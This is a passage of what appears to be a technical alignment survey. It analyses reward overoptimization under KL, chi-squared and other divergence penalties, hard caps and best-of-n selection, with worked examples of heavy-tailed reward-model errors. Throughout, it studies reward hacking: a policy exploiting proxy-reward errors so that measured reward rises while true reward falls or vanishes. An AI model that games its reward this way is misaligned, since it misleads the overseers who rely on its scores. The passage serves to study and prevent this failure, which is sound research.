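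The same problem affects every power divergence of order between 0 and 1, for which the limit is 1/(1 − p). That range includes all the α-divergences that Wang and colleagues proposed for preference training, and the orders for which Labbi and colleagues proved favorable sample-size results. Penalties of these orders avoid zero probabilities and are easier to optimize, but they lose KL's protection against light-tailed errors.

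*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) provides a way to compare penalties at the same divergence budget δ. If scores above x have reference probability P, a policy within the budget can raise that probability to roughly P · f⁻¹(δ/P), where f⁻¹ is the inverse of f for large ratios. With a Pareto tail, the raised probability falls only like 1/log x under KL. For example, with a tail index of 3, scores above a million have a reference probability of 10^(−18). With a budget of 0.1, a policy can reach such scores 10% of the time under total variation, about 0.3% of the time under KL, and less than once in a billion draws under chi-squared. The corresponding proxy gains are about 150,000, 4,000 and 0.0007.

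### Limits versus penalties

Much of the work on risk limits the divergence instead of subtracting a penalty. In *Convex Risk Measures based on Divergence*, Dommel and Pichler (2020) proved that the worst case for the absolute value of a loss under such a limit is finite exactly when the conjugate has a finite expectation at some scale. A penalty fixes that scale at β. This difference doesn't matter for power divergences, but with exponential tails, a KL limit always gives a finite optimum, while a KL penalty does so only if β is large enough.

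The difference is much larger for Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order p increases with the power divergence of order p, so limiting one is equivalent to limiting the other. Zhang and colleagues accordingly assume a finite moment of order q = p/(p − 1) when they derive the optimal policy under a Rényi limit. Their separate bound on proxy gain covers tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), but not lognormal or Pareto tails. Hölder's inequality gives a bound for those tails when E0[|U|^q] is finite, because expected proxy reward is at most E0[w^p]^(1/p) times E0[|U|^q]^(1/q).

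But their experiments subtract the Rényi divergence as a penalty, and the guarantee for a Rényi limit doesn't carry over to a penalty because the divergence is defined with a logarithm. A policy that produces only outputs scoring above t, in their original proportions, has a Rényi divergence of −log P(U > t) at every order. With a heavy tail, this divergence grows more slowly than t, while expected proxy reward exceeds t, so the penalized objective has no maximum for any β. The same is true under KL, although here it happens with policies far from the reference policy rather than close to it. Subtracting the chi-squared divergence itself, without the logarithm, avoids the problem when the variance is finite.

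### Penalties and tails compared

The table shows whether the optimum is finite when V is bounded and the error has the given upper tail. A finite optimum is necessary for control, since without one some policy with higher proxy reward always scores better on the objective, regardless of its effect on V. But a finite optimum doesn't guarantee that true reward improves. In the earlier example with three outputs, every penalty has a finite optimum because there are only three scores. If β is small enough, however, KL and chi-squared both move almost all probability to the hack, and expected true reward falls from 0.743 to about 0.4.

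| Penalty | Gaussian | Exponential, mean 1 | Lognormal | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger, total variation | No | No | No | No | No |
| KL | Yes | Only if β > 1 | No | No | No |
| Order 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chi-squared | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| exp(w − 1) − w | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
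| Hard cap on w | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

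## True gain under a chi-squared penalty when errors are Pareto-tailed

If the error has a Pareto tail of index above 2, a chi-squared penalty gives a finite optimum, but we can't infer from this alone how much true reward the optimal policy gains. In one example, half of the reference policy's outputs are correct, with V = 1, and half are wrong, with V = −1. The error X is independent of V and equals a Pareto variable of index 3 and minimum 1, minus that variable's mean of 1.5, so X has mean zero and variance 0.75. Most errors are slightly negative, but one output in a thousand has an error above 8.5.

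### While every output keeps some probability

When β is large enough that no output falls to zero, the optimal weights are w = 1 + (U − E0[U])/β. The true gain is E0[wV] − E0[V], which equals

Cov(U, V)/β = (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β.

Since V and X are independent, their covariance is zero and the true gain is Var(V)/β. The proxy gain is Var(U)/β, so true reward makes up a fraction

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

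of the proxy gain, and error makes up the rest.

The lowest possible score in the example is −1.5, for a wrong output with the most negative error, so these formulas hold when β is at least 1.5. At β = 2, the proxy gain is 0.875, of which 0.50 (57%) is true gain. The policy gives a correct output 75% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference policy.

The same fraction is the slope of the straight line that best predicts V from U. Linear regression splits V into a part that this line predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with U. Weights that are linear in U can't change the average of anything uncorrelated with U, so only the predicted part contributes to true gain. True gain is therefore a constant fraction of proxy gain, even when the relationship between V and U is far from linear, as it is here.

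When V and X are independent, the slope also equals the squared correlation between U and V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write this correlation as 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is Var(X)/Var(V). If the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.9, the gain in true reward is therefore 81% of the gain in proxy reward, as long as every output still has positive probability.

The true gain is Var(V)/β regardless of the variance of the error, provided that β is large enough for every output to keep some probability. Under that condition, larger errors raise only the proxy gain at a given β. If errors could be arbitrarily negative, some outputs would always score below the threshold λ, and the formula would only be an approximation for large β.

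### Errors that favor wrong outputs

A negative covariance between V and X reduces the true gain at a given β, and makes it negative once the covariance is below −Var(V). If the reward model in the example also overrates every wrong output by 1.5 points and underrates every correct one by 1.5, the covariance is −1.5. At β = 2, the proxy gain is then 0.50 and the true gain is −0.25. Raising β makes the loss smaller, but the true gain stays negative.

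A mild negative covariance, however, can increase the true gain per point of proxy gain. Suppose the true reward V has variance 4 and the error X has variance 1. If their covariance is −1 instead of zero, the true gain falls from 4/β to 3/β, while the proxy gain falls from 5/β to 3/β. The true gain per point of proxy gain therefore rises from 0.8 to 1, because the errors cancel some of the variation in true reward.

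Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found the same regression slope in a different setting, where V and X are jointly normal and only outputs that score above some level m are selected. As m grows, the average true reward of those outputs approaches m times the slope. They assume that V has a larger variance than X, so the covariance cannot fall below −Var(V) and the slope stays positive.

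### The rise and fall of true gain

Back in the example with independent errors, the threshold λ rises above the lowest score when β falls below 1.5, and the policy starts to drop outputs. The constraint that the weights average to 1 requires the reference-average of (U − λ)₊ to equal β, where the subscript replaces negative values with zero. This average has a simple form within each group:

- Among correct outputs, it is 1 − λ for λ up to 0.5 and 1/(2(λ + 0.5)²) above that.
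- Among wrong outputs, it is −1 − λ for λ up to −1.5 and 1/(2(λ + 2.5)²) above that.

β is the mean of the two numbers, and the true gain is their difference divided by their sum. The table gives the results, including the fraction of reference outputs that keep nonzero probability.

| β | λ | Reference outputs kept | True gain | Proxy gain | True gain as a share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
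| 2 | −2.00 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 57% |
| 1.5 | −1.50 | 100% | 0.67 | 1.17 | 57% |
| 1 | −0.82 | 61% | 0.82 | 1.51 | 54% |
| 0.63 | −0.17 | 54% | 0.85 | 1.85 | 46% |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 52% | 0.81 | 2.76 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 10% | 0.64 | 5.45 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 5.78 | 0.3% | 0.27 | 19.8 | 1.4% |
| 0.004 | 9.81 | 0.07% | 0.175 | 32.1 | 0.5% |

True gain peaks at 0.85 when β is about 0.63, and the policy is then correct 93% of the time. Proxy gain keeps rising as β falls further, and the peak in true gain can't be identified from the proxy scores.

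The rise and fall come from how the chance of being correct changes with the score. Every output that scores below 0.5 is wrong. Just above 0.5, about 99% of outputs are correct. That share drops to 86% at a score of 3, 67% at a score of 10 and 52% at a score of 100, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error, and correct and wrong outputs are about equally likely to have such an error. Lowering β from 2 to 0.63 mainly takes probability away from wrong outputs with low scores. Lowering it further mostly moves probability from ordinary correct outputs to outputs with extreme scores, almost half of which are wrong.

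### Why the gain returns to zero

An output whose score U is above the threshold λ gets weight proportional to U − λ, the length of the range of cutoffs t between λ and U. The chi-squared policy is therefore equivalent to picking a random cutoff t above λ, with probability proportional to the chance that a reference output scores above t, and then drawing from the reference outputs that do. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true reward of outputs scoring above t returns to the reference average as t grows. The chi-squared policy is a mixture of these selections, so its true gain must also go to zero as λ rises.

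We can also find how fast this happens. Suppose V is bounded. When λ is large, the average of (U − λ)₊ among outputs with true reward v is roughly proportional to

(λ − v)^(−(a − 1)) ≈ λ^(−(a − 1)) · (1 + (a − 1)v/λ).

So an extra point of true reward raises an output's average weight by a fraction of only (a − 1)/λ. Averaging V with these weights gives a true gain of about

(a − 1) Var(V)/λ.

In the example, the true gain is about 2/λ. At β = 0.004 this approximation gives 0.204, somewhat above the exact 0.175, and the two get closer as λ rises. For small β, λ is about 1/√(2β), so the true gain is about 2√(2β), and dividing β by four halves it. The proxy gain is about 3λ, so each doubling of the proxy gain halves the true gain.

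With independent Pareto errors, the true gain under other power divergences, including those of higher order, also goes to zero as λ grows. The weights for order p are proportional to (U − λ)₊ raised to the power 1/(p − 1), and the same calculation gives a true gain of about (a − 1/(p − 1)) Var(V)/λ. As p goes to infinity, this becomes a · Var(V)/λ, the result for a hard cap on w.

The true gain never becomes negative in this setting, though. For any error, raising V raises the output's weight or leaves it at zero, so better outputs have higher weights on average. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes proxies for which further optimization becomes useless from those for which it becomes harmful. In the example, further optimization is harmful only compared with the peak. At β = 0.004 the policy is still correct 59% of the time, which is better than the reference policy's 50% but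 far below the 93% at the peak.

### How much of this is in published work

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published result. It proves that if a bounded true reward has an independent error with a Pareto-like tail of index a, the average true reward of outputs that score u exceeds the overall average by about (a + 1) Var(V)/u. Under the chi-squared policy with a high threshold, the average of 1/u is about (a − 1)/((a + 1)λ). Substituting this average for 1/u gives (a − 1) Var(V)/λ, which confirms the calculation above by a different method. Gui and colleagues use their result to study best-of-n selection, which has the same limit.

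El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise and fall when they selected a top fraction of outputs by proxy score. In their model, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. The average true reward of the selected outputs rises, falls sharply, and then returns to its value without selection. They estimate that even if the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.99, selecting less than about the top 14% can do harm.

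Nobody appears to have published a formula for the true gain under a chi-squared penalty with Pareto errors, so Var(V)/β, (a − 1) Var(V)/λ and the numbers in the table rest on the derivations above. The published guarantees for this kind of penalty are bounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a Rényi limit prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but their theorem bounds only the expected proxy reward. That is not enough, because in the example the expected proxy reward is finite at every β and the true gain still vanishes as β shrinks.

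Hsu and colleagues bound the true reward from below by subtracting from the proxy gain the largest average error that the coverage coefficient allows under the new policy. They assume bounded rewards, but this step also works in the example. At β = 2, the bound guarantees only that true reward falls by at most 0.16, while it actually rises by 0.50. The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible correlation between the errors and the policy's weights, whereas independent errors are correlated with the weights only to the extent that the weights depend on the score. A later section covers a sharper lower bound based on the correlation between U and V.

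### Comparison with KL, and with a heavier tail

Under KL, the objective in this example is infinite at every β, so there is no optimal policy whose true gain we could compute. We can compare the two penalties if we cap scores at 100, which changes the score of about one reference output in a million. At β = 2, the KL-optimal policy then puts nearly all its probability on outputs at the cap, and its true gain is 0.03. The chi-squared policy's true gain remains 0.50.

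Because comparing the two penalties at the same β is unfair to KL, we compare their peak true gains, which are 0.85 for chi-squared and about 0.1 for KL, at a β of about 9. At any β below that, the KL-penalized policy starts to concentrate on outputs at the ceiling before it has moved much probability from ordinary wrong outputs to ordinary correct ones. Raising the ceiling to 1,000 lowers KL's peak true gain to below 0.02.

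These numbers are for the exact optimum, which training may not find. A training run that never samples any of the one-in-a-million outputs cannot learn that they score so highly, so under KL it could achieve a much higher true gain than the optimum does.

If the error has an index of 1.5 instead of 3, the chi-squared objective has no maximum either, unless the scores have a ceiling. With β = 10 and a ceiling of one million, every output keeps some probability, so the true gain is still Var(V)/β, or 0.1. But the proxy gain is about 400, and almost all of that is error, so it is nearly useless as a measure of progress.

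### When wrong outputs have the heavier tail

At large β, the true gain depends only on the covariance between V and X, so independence matters less there than in the limit as β goes to zero. Suppose the errors of wrong outputs have a tail index of 2.5, while those of correct outputs keep an index of 3, and the errors in each group still average zero. The covariance is then zero, and the true gain at β = 2 is exactly 0.50, as before. But wrong outputs now dominate the extreme scores, so the true gain becomes negative when β falls below about 0.058. At β = 0.004 it is −0.67, which means the policy is correct only 17% of the time. As β goes to zero, so does the probability that the policy is correct.

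So the correlation between proxy and true reward on reference outputs predicts the true gain under weak optimization, but not whether strong optimization will do harm. Predicting harm would mean comparing the tails of the errors on good and bad outputs, which requires true labels for outputs with very high scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the possible harm is unlimited. In their construction, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but its tail is heavier at lower true reward. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then drives expected true reward to minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true reward cannot be negative and falls to its minimum of zero. In that example, large errors occur mostly on outputs with low true reward, and true reward falls faster when the error has a lighter Pareto tail. Both results concern selecting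 outputs that score above a cutoff. The chi-squared policy is a mixture of such selections, so the results carry over to it.

Dependence between the error and the true reward can remove the gain even when every error is light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, but the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the average true reward of the top-scoring outputs returns to zero.

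## True gain given up when errors are light-tailed

A chi-squared penalty keeps much more true gain than KL when the errors are Pareto-tailed, but it can give some up when they are light-tailed. To measure the loss, suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero under the reference policy, so that a high score is always good evidence of high true reward. In the numerical examples below, V and X each have variance 1, so U has variance 2.

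### True gain at the same β

Gao and colleagues prove in an appendix that, in this setting, outputs that score u have an average true reward of u · Var(V)/Var(U). The optimal policy's weights depend only on the score, so true gain is Var(V)/Var(U) times proxy gain under every penalty and at every β. In the example, this ratio is one half. More proxy reward therefore always brings more true reward, so there is no overoptimization.

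The size of the gain depends on how steeply the weights rise with the score. Stein's lemma says that for a normal variable U with mean zero, the average of U · g(U) is the variance of U times the average slope of g. Applying it to the density ratio w gives

true gain = Var(V) · E0[dw/dU].

Under KL, w is proportional to exp(U/β), so its slope in U is w/β. Since w averages to 1, the slope averages to 1/β, and the true gain is Var(V)/β.

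Under chi-squared, the slope is 1/β above the threshold λ and zero below it. The true gain is therefore

Var(V) · P(U > λ)/β.

For large β, nearly every output lies above λ and the two penalties agree. As β falls, λ rises, and the chance that an output exceeds it shrinks almost as fast as β does.

| β | Outputs kept by chi-squared | True gain, chi-squared | True gain, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 | 1 |
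| 0.25 | 28% | 1.14 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 1.39 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.9% | 1.93 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.24% | 2.39 | 1,000 |

To find the growth rate under chi-squared, recall that λ must make the reference-average of (U − λ)₊ equal to β. For large λ this average falls roughly like exp(−λ²/(2Var(U))), so λ is about √(2Var(U) log(1/β)). The policy's outputs mostly score just above λ, which makes the proxy gain about λ and the true gain about

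Var(V) · √(2 log(1/β)/Var(U)).

With unit variances this is √(log(1/β)), or 2.15 at β = 0.01 and 2.63 at β = 0.001. Both values are about 10% too high, and the error shrinks very slowly as β falls. For a power divergence of any order p above 1, the same argument replaces log(1/β) with log(1/β)/(p − 1). The gain therefore still grows slowly as β falls, though order 1.25 gains about twice as much as chi-squared when β is very small.

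The KL figures in the table are harder to attain than they look. At β = 0.25, the average output of the KL policy scores 8, and the reference policy exceeds that score about once in 130 million draws. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is 16, whereas Gao and colleagues reached a divergence of about 10 by choosing the best of 60,000 outputs.

### The general result for light tails

Kwa and colleagues proved in their Theorem 4 that the unlimited true gain under KL regularization extends beyond normal distributions. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution, expected true reward under the KL-optimal policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

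The last step of the printed proof appears to assume the result, but the independence of V and the error X gives a short alternative. Because exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), the KL policy changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if there were no error. V is unbounded, so as β falls, nearly all probability moves to higher and higher values of V. The tails must fall faster than every exponential, because with exponential tails the KL objective has no maximum at small β.

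So at a given β, an independent error does not reduce the true gain under KL. This qualifies a conclusion of Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* expresses the true gain under KL as the covariance, under the reference policy, between V and the weights. It uses this to derive the true reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of V, and concludes that the loss grows as the error grows and as β falls. But if the error is independent of V, the paper's formula gives a loss of zero at every β. The error only raises the KL divergence, Var(U)/(2β²), which doubles in the example.

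True gain also grows without limit under chi-squared. By another theorem of Kwa and colleagues, selecting only outputs that score above a cutoff t makes their average true reward go to infinity with t if V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and the error is independent of V and has a tail that falls faster than every exponential. The chi-squared policy is a mixture of such selections with cutoffs above λ, so its true gain goes to infinity as λ does.

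When V and X are not independent, the slow growth under chi-squared can be an advantage. Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. U still has variance 2, but higher scores now mean lower true reward on average. At β = 0.25, true reward falls by 2 under KL and by 0.57 under chi-squared. As β falls further, the loss grows like 1/β under KL but only like √(log(1/β)) under chi-squared.

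### Matching the budgets

The same β can lead to different amounts of divergence under different penalties, so the next table compares the policies at equal divergence as well as at equal β. Each row compares the true gain of the chi-squared policy at one β with that of three KL policies: one with the same β, one with the same KL divergence from π0, and one with the same chi-squared divergence from π0.

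| β for chi-squared | Chi-squared policy | KL policy, equal β | KL policy, equal KL | KL policy, equal chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.14 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| 0.012 | 1.89 | 83 | 2.04 | 1.48 |
| 7.6 × 10^(−8) | 3.79 | 13 million | 3.93 | 2.80 |

The optimal policy under either a KL or a chi-squared penalty has the highest proxy gain possible at its level of that divergence. True gain here is always half of proxy gain, so each penalty must also give the higher true gain when the two are compared at equal values of its own divergence.

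At equal KL divergence, the two policies have similar true gains. The chi-squared policy puts its probability on values of U just above λ, so for large λ its KL divergence is about −log P(U > λ), or λ²/(2Var(U)) to leading order. A KL policy with proxy gain m has a divergence of exactly m²/(2Var(U)). Setting the two divergences equal gives m ≈ λ, and the ratio of the true gains approaches 1. In the table, the chi-squared policy achieves 90%, 93% and 96% of the KL policy's true gain.

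A KL budget also limits the proxy gain that any other penalty could achieve. Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can have a proxy gain above √(2σ² · KL). With normal scores, the KL policy reaches this bound exactly. A better algorithm can't exceed it, as Mroueh points out, although a reference policy with heavier-tailed scores would raise it.

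At equal chi-squared divergence, the chi-squared policy's gain approaches √2 times the KL policy's as the divergence grows. The chi-squared policy's coverage coefficient E0[w²] is roughly 1/P(U > λ), or exp(λ²/(2Var(U))) to leading order, while a KL policy with proxy gain m has a coefficient of exp(m²/Var(U)). Setting these equal gives m ≈ λ/√2. The ratios in the table are 1.21, 1.28 and 1.35, still below the limit of 1.41 even at a coverage coefficient of nearly 7 million. The KL policy's coefficient is so large because outputs that score around 2m dominate it. The policy rarely produces these outputs, but it makes them far more likely than they were under the reference policy.

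If we instead match the two policies on proxy gain, their true gains are identical and only their divergences differ. A KL policy with the true gain of 1.89 in the middle row has a KL divergence of 3.6, compared with 4.2 for the chi-squared policy. But the KL policy's chi-squared divergence is about 655, compared with 39.5 for the chi-squared policy.

### Which comparison matters in practice

The huge loss at equal β is partly an artefact of the comparison, because developers choose β. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes β as picking a point on the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Developers can lower β if they find the chi-squared policy too cautious. Still, they would need a chi-squared β of about 10^(−8) to match the true gain of 4 that the KL policy achieves at β = 0.25.

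Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that researchers usually compare methods at a fixed KL divergence, which they treat as a measure of how much of the original model's general ability remains. At equal KL divergence, chi-squared loses 4% to 10% of the true gain in the table. If the main worry is that the reward model is unreliable on rare outputs, equal chi-squared divergence is the more relevant comparison, because the coverage coefficient limits the average error.

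Neither divergence perfectly measures how hard a policy has optimized the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than choosing the best of several outputs, but that the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without measurably raising true reward. The penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, although they warned that this could depend on their training settings.

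A small β also makes the penalty harder to use. In the middle row of the table, the chi-squared policy has β = 0.012, while the KL policy with the same KL divergence has β = 0.49. When an output is already ten times as likely as under π0, its marginal penalty exceeds that of an unchanged output by 0.11 points with chi-squared and 1.13 points with KL. The chi-squared penalty is stricter only when the density ratio exceeds about 220. So during training it does little to restrain moderate changes, and its effect depends on accurate estimates of very large ratios.

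The threshold is also hard to estimate from a few samples. At β = 0.012 only one reference output in 44 scores above λ, and in the last row of the table only about one in 3.5 million does. Small β makes estimation harder for KL too. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the KL policy's reward gain by reweighting samples from the original model, which typically took fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt but more when β was small.

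At equal true gain, though, reweighting takes fewer samples under chi-squared. Reweighting n reference samples gives the equivalent of about n/E0[w²] independent samples from the new policy. For a true gain of 1.89, the equivalent of one independent sample takes about 80 reference samples under chi-squared and about 1,300 under KL. Reweighting needs many samples mostly because the new policy favors outputs that are rare under the reference policy.

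A loss of 4% to 10% at equal KL may be smaller than the shortfall of the training algorithm itself, which would make it hard to notice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, on a summarization task and a safety task. At every KL divergence they tested, both algorithms achieved only a fraction of the reward gain that the exact KL optimum would give.

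### Bounded rewards

When scores have a maximum, true gain can't grow forever under any penalty. As β goes to zero, every penalty that allows strong enough reweighting moves all probability to the highest-scoring outputs, and expected true reward approaches their average V. KL and chi-squared approach this limit at different speeds.

Suppose one output in a million scores 1 and all others score 0. At β = 0.05, the rare output has a probability of 99.8% under KL and 0.002% under chi-squared. Under chi-squared, its probability reaches 100% at β = 0.000001, while under KL it approaches 100% as β falls but never reaches it. Because there are only two scores, the rare output's probability determines the whole policy. KL and chi-squared therefore produce the same set of policies here, except for that endpoint, but at different values of β.

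With more than two scores, the policies differ. Suppose the true reward V is uniform between 0 and 1, and an independent error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. Near the ceiling of 1, expected true reward is about 1 − β under KL and 1 − (6β)^(1/3)/4 under chi-squared. At β = 0.01 these are 0.99 and 0.90, and chi-squared reaches 0.99 only when β is about 0.00001. But at equal KL divergence, the chi-squared policy's distance from the ceiling is only about 10% larger than the KL policy's, and at equal chi-squared divergence it is about 13% smaller.

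Hsu and colleagues conclude that exponential weights work better than linear ones when scores are bounded and high scores are rare. In their model, scores lie between 0 and 1 with a small average of about κ. At the same β, both kinds of weights achieve a proxy gain of κ²/β, and exponential weights add about κ³/β². Because the comparison holds β fixed, it doesn't show whether linear weights would catch up at a smaller β. The same question applies to the early saturation of chi-squared selection in their experiments, which a later section covers.

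Whether real rewards count as bounded depends on the reward model. Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because reward models usually end in a linear layer, which doesn't limit the score. If the highest possible score is far above anything the reference policy typically produces, the normal-distribution example is a better guide than the bounded ones.

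## Best-of-n selection as a capped density ratio

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the reference policy π0 and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It uses no penalty, but it never makes an output more than n times as likely as it was under π0.

### The density ratio and its divergences

Let q be an output's score quantile, meaning the share of reference outputs that score lower. The output wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability q^(n−1). Since any of the n draws could be that output, the density ratio is

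w = n · q^(n−1).

The best-of-n density ratio rises from 0 for the lowest-scoring outputs to n for the highest. It depends only on how the proxy ranks the outputs, so the highest-scoring output gets the same weight whether its score is ten or a million.

Under best-of-n, the average of log q is −1/n, so for continuous scores the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coverage coefficient E0[w²] is n²/(2n − 1), so the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2(2n − 1)). Ties make both divergences somewhat smaller. The table compares best-of-n with a policy that keeps only the top 1/n of reference outputs and gives each a weight of n.

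| n | KL, best-of-n | Chi-squared, best-of-n | KL, top 1/n | Chi-squared, top 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 15.6 | 4.16 | 31.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 249.6 | 6.91 | 499.5 |

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n grows like log n and its chi-squared divergence like n/4.

### The exact optimum under a cap

Under a cap of M on the density ratio, the policy with the highest expected proxy score gives weight M to the top 1/M of outputs and zero to the rest. To prove this, let w\* be these weights and t the score at the cutoff. Any other weights w that respect the cap are at most w\* above t and at least w\* below it, so E0[(w\* − w)(U − t)] cannot be negative. Both sets of weights average to 1, so the terms in t cancel and E0[w\*U] ≥ E0[wU].

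Best-of-n is a smoothed version of this policy. Given the second-highest score among the n draws, the highest-scoring draw is a random reference output that scores above it. So best-of-n samples from a top fraction of outputs, with the second-highest score as the cutoff. This fraction averages 2/(n + 1). Best-of-64 puts 63% of its probability on the top 1/64 of outputs and 98.5% on the top 6.4%.

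Smoothing lowers the average proxy score only slightly. In the earlier example with a Pareto tail of index 1.5, a cap of 100 allowed an average score of about 65, and best-of-100 averages about 58. As under any hard cap, the average is finite whenever the reference mean is finite.

The cap limits how much best-of-n can raise the probability of any kind of bad output. In the earlier example with five outputs, a KL penalty with β = 1 raised the probability of the rare output E from 0.1% to 82%. Best-of-64 raises it to 6.2%, however high E scores. The cap offers little protection once n is well above one over the output's reference probability, and best-of-5,000 returns E 99.3% of the time. The cap also limits rare outputs whose high scores are accurate.

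When errors are light-tailed, the cap reduces the true gain only slightly at equal KL divergence. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, best-of-64 has a true gain of 1.66, which is 93% of the KL-optimal policy's gain at the same divergence. But best-of-n would need on the order of 100 million draws per prompt to match the true gain of 4 that the KL penalty achieves at β = 0.25.

### Selecting outputs above a high score

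Kwa and colleagues studied selection above a cutoff t to find out whether the failure they had proved for KL was peculiar to KL. Their Theorem 5 is the result, used earlier, that with a heavy-tailed error the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the reference average as t grows. It assumes that:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, meaning that the sum of two independent draws of X is about twice as likely to exceed a very high level as a single draw is. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
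- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

For an output with an ordinary V, the chance that X is large enough to bring the score above t, P(X > t − V), is almost the same as P(X > t), so a high score gives almost no information about V. The third assumption limits how common outputs with a true reward close to t can be. Each of these adds about t to the average, so they must be rarer than large errors by more than a factor of t.

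Theorem 6 covers the light-tailed case, where that average goes to infinity. It also assumes independence, and requires that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) go to zero. V must have a finite mean and no upper limit, but its tail can be light or heavy. At high scores, one more point of error becomes much less likely, so a high V becomes the better explanation.

Both results carry over to best-of-n, because the runner-up's score rises without limit as n grows. Neither covers exponential errors, for which the ratio in Theorem 6 converges to a constant. Gui and colleagues cover this case for bounded true rewards. If the error is Laplace-distributed with scale b, which gives it an exponential tail, the true reward under best-of-n levels off at the value obtained by optimizing V directly with a KL penalty with β = b. For example, if V is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and b = 1, this value is 0.76.

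### How fast the gain fades

For a bounded V and an independent error with a Pareto tail of index a starting at 1, Gui and colleagues prove that the true gain for large n is about

(a + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/a) · Var(V) / n^(1/a),

where Γ is the gamma function. The winner's score grows like n^(1/a), and the information that a score carries about V shrinks in proportion to the score. Keeping the top 1/n gives the same rate with a slightly smaller constant (3 instead of 3.57 for a = 3 and Var(V) = 1).

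The next table shows best-of-n on the earlier example in which half the outputs are correct (V = 1), half are wrong (V = −1), and the error has a Pareto tail of index 3.

| n | True gain | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 1.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 2.44 |
| 64 | 0.65 | 4.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 12.2 |

The true gain peaks at 0.85 at n = 7, which matches the peak under a chi-squared penalty to two decimals. At large n, the true gain halves each time n increases eightfold. With a tail index of 1.5, it would halve with less than a threefold increase. The cap therefore keeps the proxy score finite at a tail index where the chi-squared penalty fails, but the true gain disappears faster.

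The best n depends mostly on the tail index of the errors. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n for a true reward of 0 or 1 with Student-t errors, whose tail index equals their degrees of freedom. The optimum was n = 5 at index 1, 11 at index 3 and 22 to 24 at index 5. Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these values.

### Whether a decline is inevitable

True reward can fall even when the error is not heavy-tailed. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, make no assumption about error tails. They consider the average true reward at each score quantile and conclude that, as n grows, expected true reward under best-of-n rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The pattern depends on whether average true reward rises or falls with the score at the bottom and at the top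 of the ranking. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, expected true reward must fall once n is large enough.

Their theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose outputs are good only if their score quantile is between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 0.98 and 0.998. The chance that best-of-n returns a good output is then

0.8^n − 0.5^n + 0.998^n − 0.98^n.

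It rises to 44% at n = 3, falls to 26% at n = 12, climbs to 70% near n = 130 and drops to 14% at n = 1,000. The proof is wrong because it applies a rule about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove the correct version, which is that true reward under best-of-n has no more turning points than the curve of true reward against score quantile. The single-peak result therefore holds whenever that curve has a single peak.

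### Choosing n

To find the best n, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and looks for the n at which the derivative of expected true reward is zero:

∫ V(q) · (1 + n log q) · q^(n−1) dq = 0,

where V(q) is the average true reward at quantile q. In a toy example of theirs, V(q) is proportional to q^12 · (1 − q), with a maximum of 1. The solution is n = √(12 · 13), or about 12.5. Expected true reward is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at n = 80. If the curve has several peaks, the equation has several solutions and one has to compare them.

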